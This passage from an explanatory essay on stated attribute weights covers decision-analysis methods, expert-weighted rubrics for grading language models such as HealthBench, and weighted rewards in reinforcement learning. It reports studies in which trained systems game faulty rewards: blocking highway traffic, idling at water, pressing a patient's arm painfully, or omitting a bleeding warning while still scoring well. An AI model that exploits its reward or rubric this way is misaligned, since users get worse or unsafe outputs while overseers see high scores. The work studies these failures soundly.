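| Question | CD player | Television |
|---|---|---|
| How much more would you pay to save an hour's travel? | $16 an hour | $29 an hour |
| How much longer would you travel for a lower price? | $40 an hour | $76 an hour |

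People valued an hour of travel nearly twice as much when buying the television as when buying the CD player, which cost a third as much, although the hour was the same in both cases. They also valued an hour more when they answered in time than when they answered in money. This fits Huber and colleagues' finding, since people who overweight money when answering in money will offer few dollars for an hour, and people who overweight time when answering in time will offer few minutes for a discount.

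### Asking better questions

Swing weighting works better than asking about importance, but in Fischer's experiments people still made less than two thirds of the required adjustment. Baron recommends letting people supply both ranges. For example, the interviewer asks people to name a loss of parkland and a tax increase that would be equally bad, instead of asking what a 10% loss of new parkland is worth in taxes. Baron and Joshua Greene found in 1996 that this made answers more sensitive to quantity.

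Few people can sensibly divide 100 points among a dozen attributes. Netzer and Srinivasan's method instead asks a person to rank the attributes by how valuable it would be to improve each one from its worst level to its best, and then to divide 100 points between two of these improvements at a time. Comparing every pair of 12 attributes would take 66 questions, so a computer chooses the most useful pairs as it goes along.

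The first three questions compare the attributes ranked first, middle and last, and the computer estimates the weights of the others from their ranks. To find where these estimates could be furthest off, it takes each part of the ranking and multiplies the difference in weight between the two ends by the number of attributes in between. In one person's answers about digital cameras, resolution had a weight of 21.4, battery life 8.5 and video 0.7. Four attributes ranked between resolution and battery life, and five between battery life and video. This gives 52 for the first group and 39 for the second, so the computer next asked about price, which was in the middle of the first group.

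Netzer and Srinivasan tested the method with 151 people, who first ranked two sets of four cameras, none of which dominated another in its set. The 52 people who used the adaptive method answered about 18 paired questions each, and their weights identified the favorite camera in 61% of sets, compared with 25% for guessing. The other methods, which included ordinary importance ratings and two that asked people to compare partly described cameras, were right in about 40% to 45%. The adaptive method also did better in a second study, which used laptops described by 14 attributes. It predicted better there than a fixed set of paired questions, so the computer's choice of questions helped, in addition to the simpler format.

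An interviewer can also show people where their answers are inconsistent and ask them to resolve the inconsistencies. When Baron and colleagues did this with health judgments, people raised no serious objections, and different measures then agreed better. Pöyhönen recommends that analysts combine methods and discuss the results with people as they go. Her evidence that familiarity with the method reduces bias is preliminary because the groups were small.

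### Why taught weights still come out well

These effects are compatible with the high matching indices in the diamond experiments. The students who learned John and Edwards's first rule saw every attribute on the same 0-to-10 scale, and the ranges did not change between the lesson and the interview. A student could therefore ignore the difference between the value of a point and the value of the whole range without making an error. The interviewer also asked about the same four attributes the students had used, so no attribute was split. If people's numbers mainly express an order, ratio judgments should do no better than rankings, which is what John and Edwards found.

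The matching index can also stay high when the stated weights are wrong. If the job seeker keeps her weights at .50 and .50 when they should be one third and two thirds, her composites still correlate .95 with the correct ones, provided pay and commuting are uncorrelated and their scores are equally spread. Similarly, composites from the answers 10, 20, 40 and 70 correlate .90 with those from 70, 80, 90 and 100, although the weights look very different. In Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt's first experiment, the students' revised weights led to the same best option as the correct weights in 37 of 40 cases.

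However, the job seeker's .95 falls to .71 if pay and commuting correlate −.8, and the .90 falls to .74 if every pair of the four attributes correlates −.3. An analyst can easily create this situation by asking for weights before drawing up a shortlist, because removing the weak options may narrow some ranges more than others and leave the attributes negatively correlated.

In that case the analyst can recalculate the weights without asking again, as Harry Otway and Ward Edwards did in 1977 for nuclear waste sites. Their experts had stated weights for ranges that were often much wider than the actual sites covered, so they multiplied each weight by the fraction of the original range that the sites did cover, then rescaled the results to sum to 1. This works if each additional unit of an attribute is worth the same and the experts had the original ranges in mind when they answered.

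## Human-set weights in grading AI systems

Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, use stated weights to grade answers to questions that have no single correct answer. An expert writes a rubric, a list of things a good answer should do, and gives each item a number of points. A grader, usually another language model, marks each item as met or not met. In the simplest version, the score is the share of the available points that the answer earns:

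score = Σ wᵢzᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Here wᵢ is the number of points for item i, and zᵢ is 1 if the answer meets the item and 0 otherwise. Rubric writers usually call the items "criteria", but in the additive model they are attributes with two levels.

Suppose someone who takes a blood thinner asks a chatbot whether ibuprofen is safe for a headache. A physician writes four grading items, and a grader marks two answers against them.

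| Item | Points | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warns that the combination can cause bleeding | 8 | Met | Not met |
| Asks about other medicines and illnesses | 5 | Met | Met |
| Suggests paracetamol instead | 5 | Not met | Met |
| Uses plain language | 2 | Not met | Met |

Answer A earns 13 of the 20 points (.65) and answer B earns 12 (.60). If the physician had given the warning 6 points instead of 8, B would have won with 12 of 18 points (.67) to A's 11 (.61). A ranks higher only if the warning is worth more than 7 points, the total for the two items that only B meets. Asking about other medicines doesn't affect the order, because both answers do it.

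Each item has only two levels, so its range is always the step from not met to met, which removes some of the trouble with ranges. An item's points are a swing weight if the physician was thinking of the value of that step when assigning them. But the points don't show how much an item affects a ranking of models. If nearly every model uses plain language, an item that rewards plain language will hardly separate them, even if it is worth 10 points.

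### HealthBench

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, has 5,000 health conversations, each ending with a message for a model to answer. Some of the conversations are synthetic, and others come from people who were trying to make models fail. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, OpenAI worked with 262 physicians who had practiced in 60 countries. Physicians wrote a rubric for each conversation. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ClinConsensus*, report 48,562 rubric items in total, with a median of 11 per conversation.

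Each item carries from −10 to 10 points, but never 0. Items with negative points describe things an answer should not do. An answer's score is the sum of the points for all the items it meets, including the negative ones, divided by the sum of all the positive points. A bad answer can score below zero.

Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025), who develop a medical assistant, work through an example in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*. A user has a hemophilia patient whose joint is still bleeding after treatment and whose blood pressure is falling. The assistant recommends fluids and more clotting factor but doesn't specify a dose or tell the user to call for emergency help.

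| Item | Points | Points received |
|---|---|---|
| Tells the user to call for help in the first one or two sentences | 10 | 0 |
| Fails to tell the user to call for emergency help | −10 | −10 |
| Mentions fluids | 7 | 7 |
| Recommends clotting factor with a specific dose | 8 | 0 |

The score is −3/25, or −.12. If the assistant had begun by telling the user to call for help, it would have scored 17/25, or .68. The omission therefore lowered the score by 20 points, although the physician assigned only 10 points to the advice. The two items differ slightly, because an answer that mentioned emergency help near the end would miss the reward but avoid the penalty. The physician may have wanted this three-step scale of early, late and never. But anyone who read only the first item would underestimate how much the advice affects the score.

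The same number of points can also carry different weight in different conversations, because every conversation counts equally in a model's final score. Ten points are 40% of the positive total here but would be 10% in a rubric with 100 positive points. The rule for handling negative scores also affects the weights. Ravichandran and colleagues raise any negative score to zero before averaging, which cancels part of the penalty for dangerous answers. The official method, as *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) describes it, averages first and limits only the mean to between 0 and 1. For two conversations with scores of −.12 and .68, the official method gives .28, while raising negative scores to zero first gives .34.

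OpenAI checked only whether physicians agreed on the marks. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyzes the data from that check, in which 186 physicians made 60,896 judgments about whether answers met particular items. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Differences in how strict they were explained only 2.4% of the variation in their marks, while 81.8% depended on neither the physician nor the item, so replacing a few harsh graders would hardly reduce the disagreement. OpenAI's automatic grader, GPT-4.1, agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with each other.

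These data support the z's in the formula but not the w's, because they contain no second physician's opinion of how many points an item deserved. *GAPS* (2025) criticizes HealthBench because HealthBench's writers gave no clear rationale for ranking one item above another. For a single answer, though, a disagreement about whether it meets an item can change the score more than a disagreement about the item's points. If two physicians disagree about whether answer A warns of bleeding, its score changes by 8 points, but if they disagree about whether the warning deserves 8 points or 6, its score changes by 2.

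### How other rubrics set their weights

In *PRBench*, Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025) tried to make experts' points more consistent. They had 182 legal and financial professionals write 19,356 items for 1,100 questions. For each item, the writer first chose one of six levels, then a number within it. "Critically important" items get 8 to 10 points, "important" ones 4 to 7 and "slightly important" ones 1 to 3, and penalties have three matching levels. On this scale, the change that reversed the order of the ibuprofen answers would be from "critically important" to "important", and two experts could easily disagree about that. When independent experts reviewed the finished rubrics, agreement was 93.9%, but this figure covers only whether the items were valid, and a valid item can still have the wrong points.

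*Xpertbench* (2026), from ByteDance, covers 1,346 professional tasks in fields such as finance, law and education. A language model drafts each rubric and an expert revises it. The expert labels each item essential, important or optional and gives it 1 to 10 points, with no rule about how to spread the points across items. At least one other expert reviews the items and their points and can send them back for revision. This review is only a weak check on the weights, because a reviewer who sees a colleague's 8 may accept it even if they would have chosen a different number on their own. The main text reports how well the automatic grader agreed with experts, but it doesn't report any test of the points.

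In Wang, Jung and colleagues' *ProfBench* (2025), experts also decide how important each item is. When other experts marked some of the answers again, agreement on the marks was nearly perfect (a kappa of .912, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), but this figure doesn't measure agreement on the items' importance.

Zheng and colleagues give equal weight to all 30 items in each of their 2,500 Chinese clinical cases, and they acknowledge that this ignores how serious different errors are. An answer scores zero unless it meets at least 10 items. To set this threshold, they asked physicians to answer 285 of the cases and had other physicians mark the answers, which met an average of 10.2 items.

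Physicians' own answers met only a third of the items that physicians had said a good answer should meet, which is a problem for long rubrics. The physicians may have written hurriedly or left out what they thought unimportant. If they left out what they thought unimportant, equal weights give much of the score to things that experts would not bother to say. The threshold doesn't fix this, since an answer can pass by meeting ten minor items.

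### Overlapping items

Rubric writers often try to prevent double counting by banning repetition. Akyürek and colleagues forbid redundant items so that a model does not lose points twice for the same mistake. *FinProBench* (2026), a benchmark for financial work, goes further and calls for minimally correlated items. This seems too strict. Two items double count when they reward the same merit, whether or not they are correlated across answers. Thorough answers may tend both to warn of bleeding and to suggest another painkiller, but these are separate merits and deserve separate credit.

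A ban on repetition also does not prevent the splitting effect, because experts differ in how finely they divide a task. In a small check for *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), independently written rubrics had an average of 10.7 items, and pairs of rubrics differed by an average of 3.6 items. If all items are worth similar points, an expert who writes five items about formatting gives formatting more weight than an expert who writes two.

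*MBABench-2.0* (2026) grades financial spreadsheets on 129 items. Its developers fix the weight of each category, then divide that weight among the category's items. Adding items to a category makes each one count for less, but the category's total stays the same. The final weights range from 0.08% for using the right file type to 10.36% for the accuracy of the final calculation. Someone still has to choose the category weights, but there are fewer of them than item weights, and a reader can see at once how much accuracy counts relative to formatting.

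### Testing the weights

A direct test would be to ask experts which of two answers is better overall, then check whether the experts' points predict those choices better than equal weights do. Two studies from 2026 each did part of this test.

Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, compared the points experts gave rubric items with opinions about the items' importance, rather than with overall verdicts. They took 60 human-written rubrics for two benchmarks of practical work. For each task, the language model GPT-5.5 played five experts, who voted on whether each item was essential. In 12 rubrics, every item got the same number of votes. In the other 48, the rank correlation between an item's points and its votes averaged only .195. It was negative in ten rubrics, which Aich and colleagues describe as weighted backwards.

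Chance could explain most of the ten negative correlations. The reported figures imply that the correlations had a standard deviation of about .30, roughly what sampling error alone would produce in rubrics with a dozen items. Even if the true correlation were .195 in every rubric, about 12 of the 48 would come out negative. The low average is harder to explain by chance. But the panel was one language model in five roles, and five votes are a coarse measure of importance, so where the panel and a rubric's author disagree, the author may be right.

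Aich and colleagues also calculated the highest share of the score an answer could keep if it failed one essential item and met all the others. This averaged 95% across rubrics. Better weights can reduce this figure only so far, because the points in a long rubric are spread across many items.

In *Not All Criteria Matter*, Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026) tested weights against verdicts, but the weights came from language models. They used six collections of paired answers, with the better answer in each pair labelled, and counted how often that answer scored higher. They deleted any points that came with the rubrics, so their results don't show how well experts' weights work. Every method used the same items and marks, so only the weights differed. The table shows the average accuracy over the six collections for five of the methods.

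| How the weights were set | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Equal | 73.0% |
| A model assigns numbers to all items at once | 73.2% |
| A model assigns broad levels of importance | 74.5% |
| Correlated items get less weight | 74.7% |
| A model compares items two at a time | 75.7% |

Asking directly for numerical weights was hardly better than using equal weights, while asking for broad levels of importance did somewhat better. Similarly, students' exact ratios in the diamond experiment were no more accurate than their rankings. Reducing the weight of correlated items helped about as much as using broad levels, without any judgment of importance. This is the best evidence here that overlap between items distorts scores, although the method also penalizes items that are correlated but distinct.

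The most accurate method, which Yang and colleagues devised, resembles the analytic hierarchy process. It prompts a model twice to pick the more important of two items, reversing their order the second time. If the two answers agree, the more important item gets a fixed multiple of the other's weight. Otherwise, the two count as equal. The method then finds the weights that best fit all the comparisons, and prompts the model again if its answers are too inconsistent. Yang and colleagues chose the multiple separately for each collection, which probably makes the method look more accurate than it is. But on the four collections where they varied the multiple, the method beat the one that reduces the weight of correlated items at every value they tried from 2 upward.

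The gain over equal weights is still less than three percentage points, as the flat maximum would lead one to expect. Suppose a rubric has 17 items, the average in *Xpertbench*, with points spread evenly from 1 to 10, and each item is met by the same share of answers. Weighted and equally weighted scores would then correlate about .89 if the items were unrelated and about .97 if every pair correlated .2, so the weights matter mainly when two answers have similar scores.

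Other choices can matter more than the weights. In Yang and colleagues' study, changing the model that marked the items raised the accuracy of equal weights on one collection from 64.7% to 73.4%. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric research, reports that replacing items written by models with items written by experts raised graders' accuracy by about 27%. If a developer has only a few hours of an expert's time, they are probably better spent writing good items and checking the marks than adjusting points.

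Human graders sometimes ignore the rubric points. *Autorubric* (2026) uses regression to recover the points from students' total scores on four exam questions. The points explained at least 98% of the variance in scores on three questions but only 54% on the fourth, partly because teaching assistants had given 13 students full marks without marking any item as met, apparently because they could see the answer was right. An expert's overall verdict can therefore differ from a rubric-based score even if nobody disputes the points.

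### When weights change which model comes first

Developers compare whole models by averaging the scores again, over tasks, skills or separate benchmarks. The number of tasks in each field then acts as a weight, even if nobody chose it. The table shows the two leading models on a subset of 245 *Xpertbench* tasks.

| Field | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Finance | 73.25 | 84.65 |
| Law | 65.54 | 64.79 |
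| Education | 57.96 | 59.29 |
| Engineering and applied sciences | 49.58 | 42.84 |
| Humanities and social sciences | 83.02 | 80.58 |
| Published overall score | 66.20 | 64.78 |
| Equal weight for the five fields | 65.87 | 66.43 |

Claude comes first in the published ranking, but GPT comes first if the five fields count equally. Neither model scores higher in every field, so their order depends on how much weight finance should get relative to engineering. The published score also includes some tasks in computer science and healthcare. Gaps this small could be due to chance. Doubao 2.0 Pro stays third either way.

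Researchers usually measure the stability of a ranking with Kendall's τ, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. *FinTrace* (2026) ranks 13 models on financial tasks by the plain average of nine measures. Six of the nine come from a language model's judgments, so equal weights give those judgments two thirds of the total. Yet τ with the original ranking stayed at .974 or higher after dropping any one measure, giving the two kinds of measure equal weight, or taking the median instead of the mean. At most one of the 78 pairs of models changed order, and the top three stayed the same.

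*Epistemic Stance Flexibility Probing* (2026) tests how models adjust their style to a prompt. Its original ranking and the ranking under equal weights had a τ of .929. The same four models came top under every weighting tried, but the order of the first three depended on the weights. Those three models' margins of error overlapped heavily, so the data did not support a single winner in the first place.

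Even in a very large ranking, the top models can change while τ stays high. *BenchScope* (2026) examines a leaderboard that averages six benchmarks, two of which correlate .96. Removing one of that pair gave a τ of .946 with the original ranking and kept nine of the top ten models in the top ten, but the leader fell to fourth. Keeping only three benchmarks, chosen because they measure different things, lowered τ to .837 and kept only five of the original top ten in the top ten. *BenchScope* concludes that the choice of benchmarks matters more than their weights. But leaving out a benchmark is the same as giving it a weight of zero, so this conclusion rests partly on comparing large changes in weights with smaller ones.

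The weights therefore matter little to someone who wants to know roughly which models are good. They matter more to a company choosing between the top two models, or to a developer who advertises first place. A hospital can avoid part of the problem by ignoring the overall score and weighting the fields by how often its staff will use them.

### The case for and against weights set by people

People can read stated weights and argue about them. A physician who sees that an answer loses 20 points for omitting an emergency referral can say that the penalty is too large or too small, and the developer can change it. An overall verdict such as "answer A is better" is much harder to critique because it doesn't show how much each attribute counted.

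Human weights also don't require outcome data, which most of these tasks lack. Synthetic medical conversations, for example, have no real users, so nobody can check whether the advice would have helped. Researchers could instead fit weights to experts' overall verdicts. *SurveyLens* (2026) uses a form of ridge regression to learn weights for grading literature reviews, but it can apply the same rubric to many reviews in a field, whereas HealthBench has a different rubric for each conversation. For a rubric with the median 11 items, ordinary regression would need scores for at least 14 answers to the same conversation for its expected error to be finite, and many more before it was likely to beat a physician's rough judgment.

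The main objection is that the physician's judgment remains largely untested. Oskamp's clinicians could rely on textbooks, but someone assigning points for a new medical conversation has no such guide and never learns whether an item given 8 points should have been given 6. Overlapping items make this worse, because experts choose points one item at a time, while the score depends on how the items add up.

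A developer could check the weights in two easy ways, though neither would prove them right. The developer could ask a second expert to assign points to the same items without seeing the original points, which would show whether the weights depend on who wrote them. The developer could also publish the ranking under equal weights beside the official one, which would show whether the weights affect the result.

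Some errors are serious enough that no number of merits should make up for them, whatever the weights. In the ibuprofen example, answer B could still beat a competitor that warned of bleeding if the physician added enough small merits to the list. A developer who thinks nothing can make up for a missing warning should make the warning a condition for passing, as government guidance on scoring options suggests for minimum standards. The developer should then use points only to compare the answers that pass.

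## Human-set weights in training AI systems

Developers also use weighted scores to train models, so a mistake in the weights can change a model's behavior as well as its grade. In reinforcement learning, a system tries an action or an answer, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts itself to get more reward. A developer with several objectives usually scores each one and uses the weighted sum as the reward, which makes the reward an additive composite. A driving system might get scores for progress, smoothness and distance from obstacles at every moment of a trip, and its total reward is the sum of the rewards from each moment. A chatbot often gets one reward for each whole answer.

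*A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports that driving researchers who recognize several objectives typically still merge them into one number, and test only a few hand-made combinations. Similarly, *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) reports that when language models write rewards as computer code, most of the rewards are weighted sums, and later revisions mainly adjust the coefficients.

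### Where the weights come from

Some developers choose the weights themselves. *Think-with-Rubrics* (2026) divides rubric items into hard constraints and principles, and multiplies each kind by its own constant. The number of items of each kind also acts as a weight, as it does in grading.

*Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) investigates two ways of turning a rubric into a reward. The explicit version is the weighted sum that developers use in grading. In the implicit version, a language model receives all the items, labeled by importance, and gives the answer one overall score. The developer doesn't have to adjust numerical weights, but the score doesn't show how much each item counted. To find that out, someone would have to fit a regression to the model's scores, as Slovic did with the stockbrokers.

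The scoring formula can also change what the points mean. In the HealthBench example about hemophilia, failing to tell the user to call for help lowered the score from .68 to −.12. The formula in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) would raise the negative score to zero. The formula in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives credit for avoiding each penalty and divides by the sum of the absolute values of all the points, so the two scores would be .77 and .20. This second formula only shifts and shrinks the scale. Raising negative scores to zero does more damage because all answers that scored below zero then earn the same reward, so training cannot favor a bad one over a dangerous one.

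Other developers adjust the weights until the trained system does well. The expert-written reward in *REvolve* (2024) scores a simulated car on position, smoothness, speed and distance from obstacles. The basic version weights each score .25. For the tuned version, the researchers searched combinations of weights and arrived at .85, .46, .50 and .53. Most of the change is an increase in the sum of the weights, which doesn't affect what behavior earns the most reward. If the four scores were uncorrelated and equally spread, composites from the two sets of weights would correlate .97.

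Developers can also have people judge which whole answers are better, then fit the weights to those judgments. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, describe how OpenAI did this to teach a chatbot when and how to refuse unsafe requests. A language model estimates the probability that simple statements about an answer are true, such as "it contains a short apology" or "it contains judgmental language". The reward is an ordinary helpfulness score plus a weighted sum of about twenty such features. To find the weights, the researchers generated sets of answers with a known ranking. For a request that the chatbot should refuse, a set might contain one perfect refusal, two flawed refusals and one answer with the forbidden material. They then fitted weights that put the answers in the right order.

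The resulting model scored 97.1 on a combined measure of safety and usefulness, compared with 91.7 for a model trained on human feedback and 95.8 for one trained only to be helpful. These figures compare whole training methods, so they do not measure how much the fitted weights contributed.

NVIDIA's HelpSteer reward models keep the objectives separate for longer. In *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) had about 1,000 people rate answers from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, then trained models to predict all five ratings. A developer who wants a single reward still has to choose weights for them. The ratings offer some guidance, because helpfulness correlated .94 with correctness, .50 with coherence, .18 with complexity and .06 with verbosity. But these correlations are validity coefficients, which don't account for overlap between attributes.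 Helpfulness and correctness overlap so much that large weights on both would count nearly the same thing twice.

### How well experts set rewards by hand

The best-known evidence on hand-set rewards dates from 2021 to 2023, and most of it is unfavorable. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, reviewed 19 papers on driving systems. For nine of the rewards, they could compare the total for a car that stays parked with the total for a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. Seven of the nine gave the crashing car a higher total. All eight research teams that explained their design process chose a weighted sum and then adjusted its weights or attributes by trial and error.

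A reward can rank a safe trip above staying parked, and staying parked above a crash, but still accept far too many crashes. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, with 10 points for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A car that crashed on one trip in ten would average 4 points per trip, more than a parked car. Driving scores worse than parking only when the car crashes on more than one trip in six. To lower that limit to one trip in a million, the designer would need a crash penalty of about 10 million points. Knox and colleagues calculated the limit for the nine published rewards, and none required safer driving than their rough estimate for a drunk teenager. One of the nine was for a racing game, where real-world safety standards do not apply.

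A system that has just started training crashes often, so a huge penalty for crashing could teach it never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves.

Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, asked 30 people trained in reinforcement learning to design a reward for a simple game. A character on a grid has to eat as often as possible over 200 steps, but it can eat only when it is not thirsty, and food and water are in different corners. Each participant chose four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. They knew the exact goal, but 53% wrote rewards that failed to express it in at least some layouts of the game.

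One participant gave 1 point for being fed and not thirsty, .3 for being hungry but not thirsty, −.35 for being fed but thirsty, and −1 for being both hungry and thirsty. With these rewards, the character does best by standing at the water and drinking for the rest of the game, which earns .3 at every step. The numbers may seem sensible as ratings of the four situations, but the computer adds up the rewards over the whole game. Most participants (83%) rated situations one at a time in this way.

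Trial and error did not reliably correct such mistakes. Twenty-two participants tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easiest layouts. Fifteen of them had tried another reward that did much better with at least one of three standard training methods. In a separate test of 5,196 rewards, changing a single setting of the training method almost completely changed the rewards' ranking, with rank correlations between .04 and .12. A designer who adjusts weights until the results look right may therefore be fitting them to the training method, and the weights may fail when that method changes.

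Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained systems on nine deliberately faulty rewards and measured the true reward. Four of the faulty rewards had the right objectives but the wrong weights. The other five measured an objective badly, left one out or covered only part of the problem. In the paper's summary of results, true reward fell for one of the four with wrong weights and for four of the other five.

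In one failure, the designers wanted short journeys but rewarded high average speed. Larger models learned to stop a car from joining a highway. That car never arrived, but the average speed stayed high because the many cars already on the highway could keep moving fast. Changing the weights would not have fixed this reward, because it measured only speed.

These counts suggest that wrong weights are less dangerous than wrong measures, but chance alone would produce a difference this large in that direction about one time in six. The summary may also understate the harm from wrong weights. For a video game where the reward gave too little weight to smooth movement, it lists no fall in true reward as models got larger, but true reward did eventually fall with longer training.

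Researchers have since built tools to help people set rewards. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues introduced the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, a version of Kendall's τ that measures how often a reward puts pairs of attempts at a task in the same order as a person does. In a study, 11 practitioners picked rewards that trained good systems 41% more often when they used the coefficient.

In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), 11 practitioners with advanced degrees had the harder task of setting eight weights for landing a simulated spacecraft. All of them saw 15 pairs of video clips with an expert's preferences and could check the total their weights gave each clip. Six also saw the coefficient. Systems trained with those six people's final weights landed on the target 63% of the time on average, compared with 20% for the other five.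 The 20% and its standard error are what would result if one person's weights always worked and the other four's never did.

The coefficient seems to help, although the groups were tiny. The job was still slow, since people who saw the coefficient adjusted their weights an average of 44 times, compared with 50 for the others. Muslimani, Du and colleagues therefore fitted rewards directly to which attempts people preferred. On three simulated tasks, their method did as well as or better than the standard way of doing this.

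Robots trained on rewards designed by language models can also score well while behaving badly. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, language models wrote and revised rewards for simulated robots. On walking and crawling tasks, nine of 67 trained robots earned more than 75% of the score from the reward supplied with the task, but two of the researchers watched them and judged all nine unnatural. A robot meant to scratch a patient's itch also scored well, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain.

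### Why training is a harder test than ranking

When people rank existing options, bad weights can only put those options in the wrong order. But training pushes a system toward whatever behavior earns the highest reward, including behavior that nobody had seen when they chose the weights.

Suppose the true weights on two objectives are .55 and .45, but the developer uses .45 and .55. Over a varied set of outputs whose scores on the two objectives are uncorrelated and equally spread, the two weighted sums would correlate .98, so a ranking test would hardly detect the error. How much training with the wrong weights hurts the result depends on which pairs of scores the system can reach.

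| Attainable scores | What the wrong weights select | True value | Best true value | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a² + b² = 1 | a = .63, b = .77 | .697 | .711 | 2% |
| a + b = 1 | a = 0, b = 1 | .450 | .550 | 18% |

In the first row, the system can gain on one objective while losing little on the other until it is close to an extreme, so both sets of weights lead to a compromise. In the second row, every gain on one objective brings an equal loss on the other. The objective with the larger weight therefore gets everything, and weights of .49 and .51 would do as much damage as .10 and .90. McClelland showed that equal weights can fail in the same way among undominated options. Training makes such cases more likely because the system keeps improving until it can gain on one objective only by losing on another.

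Real training usually doesn't go to such extremes. Developers often penalize a language model for moving too far from its starting point. This limits how much the model can exploit a faulty reward, but also how much it can improve under a good one.

Experiments confirm that a reward can look accurate and still train a bad system. In Pan and colleagues' study, the faulty and true rewards were clearly positively correlated in most settings, including some where the true reward fell. The correlation was lower for fully trained models than for models at the start of training, so a developer who checks a reward on early outputs may overestimate its accuracy.

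*Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) provides a more direct test. It used language models to write rewards for a racing game, then took two rewards that had trained poor drivers. It changed only their weights until their totals correlated almost perfectly with those from a reward that had trained a good driver. Drivers retrained with the new weights could still do worse. One likely reason is that the rewards were matched on drives already recorded, while a new driver can try maneuvers that the matched rewards score differently.

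*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) expresses the problem as an equation:

r = αq + (1 − α)s

Here q is how acceptable an answer truly is, s is some other feature that people happened to reward, α is the weight on q, and 1 − α is the weight on s. If α is .6, a good answer with q = .8 and s = .2 gets a reward of .56, while a worse one with q = .5 and s = .9 gets .66. Training will favor the worse answer if the model can produce it. The paper constructs a case in which training lowers the share of acceptable answers, even though the reward had seemed to predict acceptability.

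Weighted sums also let a model make up for a serious omission with points that are easier to earn. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* calls this compensation. In the ibuprofen example, an answer that only asks about other medicines earns 5 of the 20 points, a reward of .25. The model can raise that to .60 by suggesting paracetamol and using plain language, without warning about bleeding. In grading, this problem arises when a model happens to give such an answer, but training can teach the model to do so regularly.

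### Asking a model for its own weights

After training, the developer needs to know which weights the model has learned. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) tested whether a language model can report these weights. They used two OpenAI models from 2024, GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini, and invented preferences for 100 characters, such as Macbeth choosing a condo. Each character compared options on five attributes with random weights between −100 and 100, so Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones.

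The researchers trained both models on 50 choices by each character, without showing the models the weights. They then had the models make new choices, and used regression to estimate the weights from those choices. In separate conversations, they asked the models how much weight they gave each attribute. The models could not look back at their choices, and because the weights were random, they could not have guessed them from common sense.

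| Correlation | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Intended weights with weights in the model's choices | .84 | .87 |
| Reported weights with weights in the model's choices | .54 | .50 |
| The same, after training on accurate reports | .74 | .75 |
| The same, for new characters with no taught weights, before that training | .46 | .40 |
| The same, for new characters, after that training | .71 | .70 |

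Versions of the models that had not seen the choices gave reports that were almost unrelated to the learned weights (.10 and −.01), so the trained models had learned something about their preferences that they could report as numbers. In the extra training, the researchers showed the trained models correct reports for half the characters and tested them on the other half. Their reports improved for the new characters, which suggests that the models learned more than how to recall weights from the experiment.

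Plunkett and colleagues compare the trained models' accuracy with the .80 that Morris and colleagues found for people choosing homes. The comparison is loose, because the human figure is an average of correlations within each person, while the models' figures pool 500 weights across all the characters. The models' figures are also hard to interpret because the weights had random signs. If the learned weights were spread as evenly from −100 to 100 as the intended ones, reports that gave every weight the correct sign but the same size would correlate about .87 with them. So a correlation of .54 or even .75 doesn't show that the models could accurately report how large their weights were.

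The reports would be a weak basis for predicting what a model will do. If the attributes were uncorrelated and normally distributed, weights that correlated .54 with the true ones would correctly predict about 68% of choices between two random options, and weights that correlated .74 would predict about 77%, compared with 50% for guessing. But the regression weights were estimated from only 50 choices per character, and errors in them probably make the reports look less accurate than they were.

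Examining a model's choices is therefore a better way for developers to check what training instilled than asking the model about its weights. It showed that the models had learned most of what the researchers intended, and it would also reveal many of the cases where they had not. Asking takes much less work and could suggest which weights to test, especially when the developer doesn't know which attributes to vary.

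Relying on a model's reports alone would be risky, particularly after training it to give them. Plunkett and colleagues used the intended weights as the correct answers in that training, but a developer most needs to know when a model's weights differ from the intended ones. The results for new characters are reassuring on this point, since the models had no intended weights to repeat for them. Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the models examine their own processes or simply learned to describe themselves accurately while learning to choose. They tested only choices between options with a few listed attributes, so it is unclear whether a model could report a tendency to deceive or seek power.

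### From accurate weights to justified use

Someone could argue that developers are justified in training AI systems with people's stated weights because people can state weights accurately. That argument needs at least five premises:

1. The people who set the weights know how much each objective should count.
2. The question they answer brings out that knowledge.
3. The weights fit the range of scores that the system's outputs actually have.
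4. The scores measure the objectives.
5. There is a standard by which the weights can be right or wrong.

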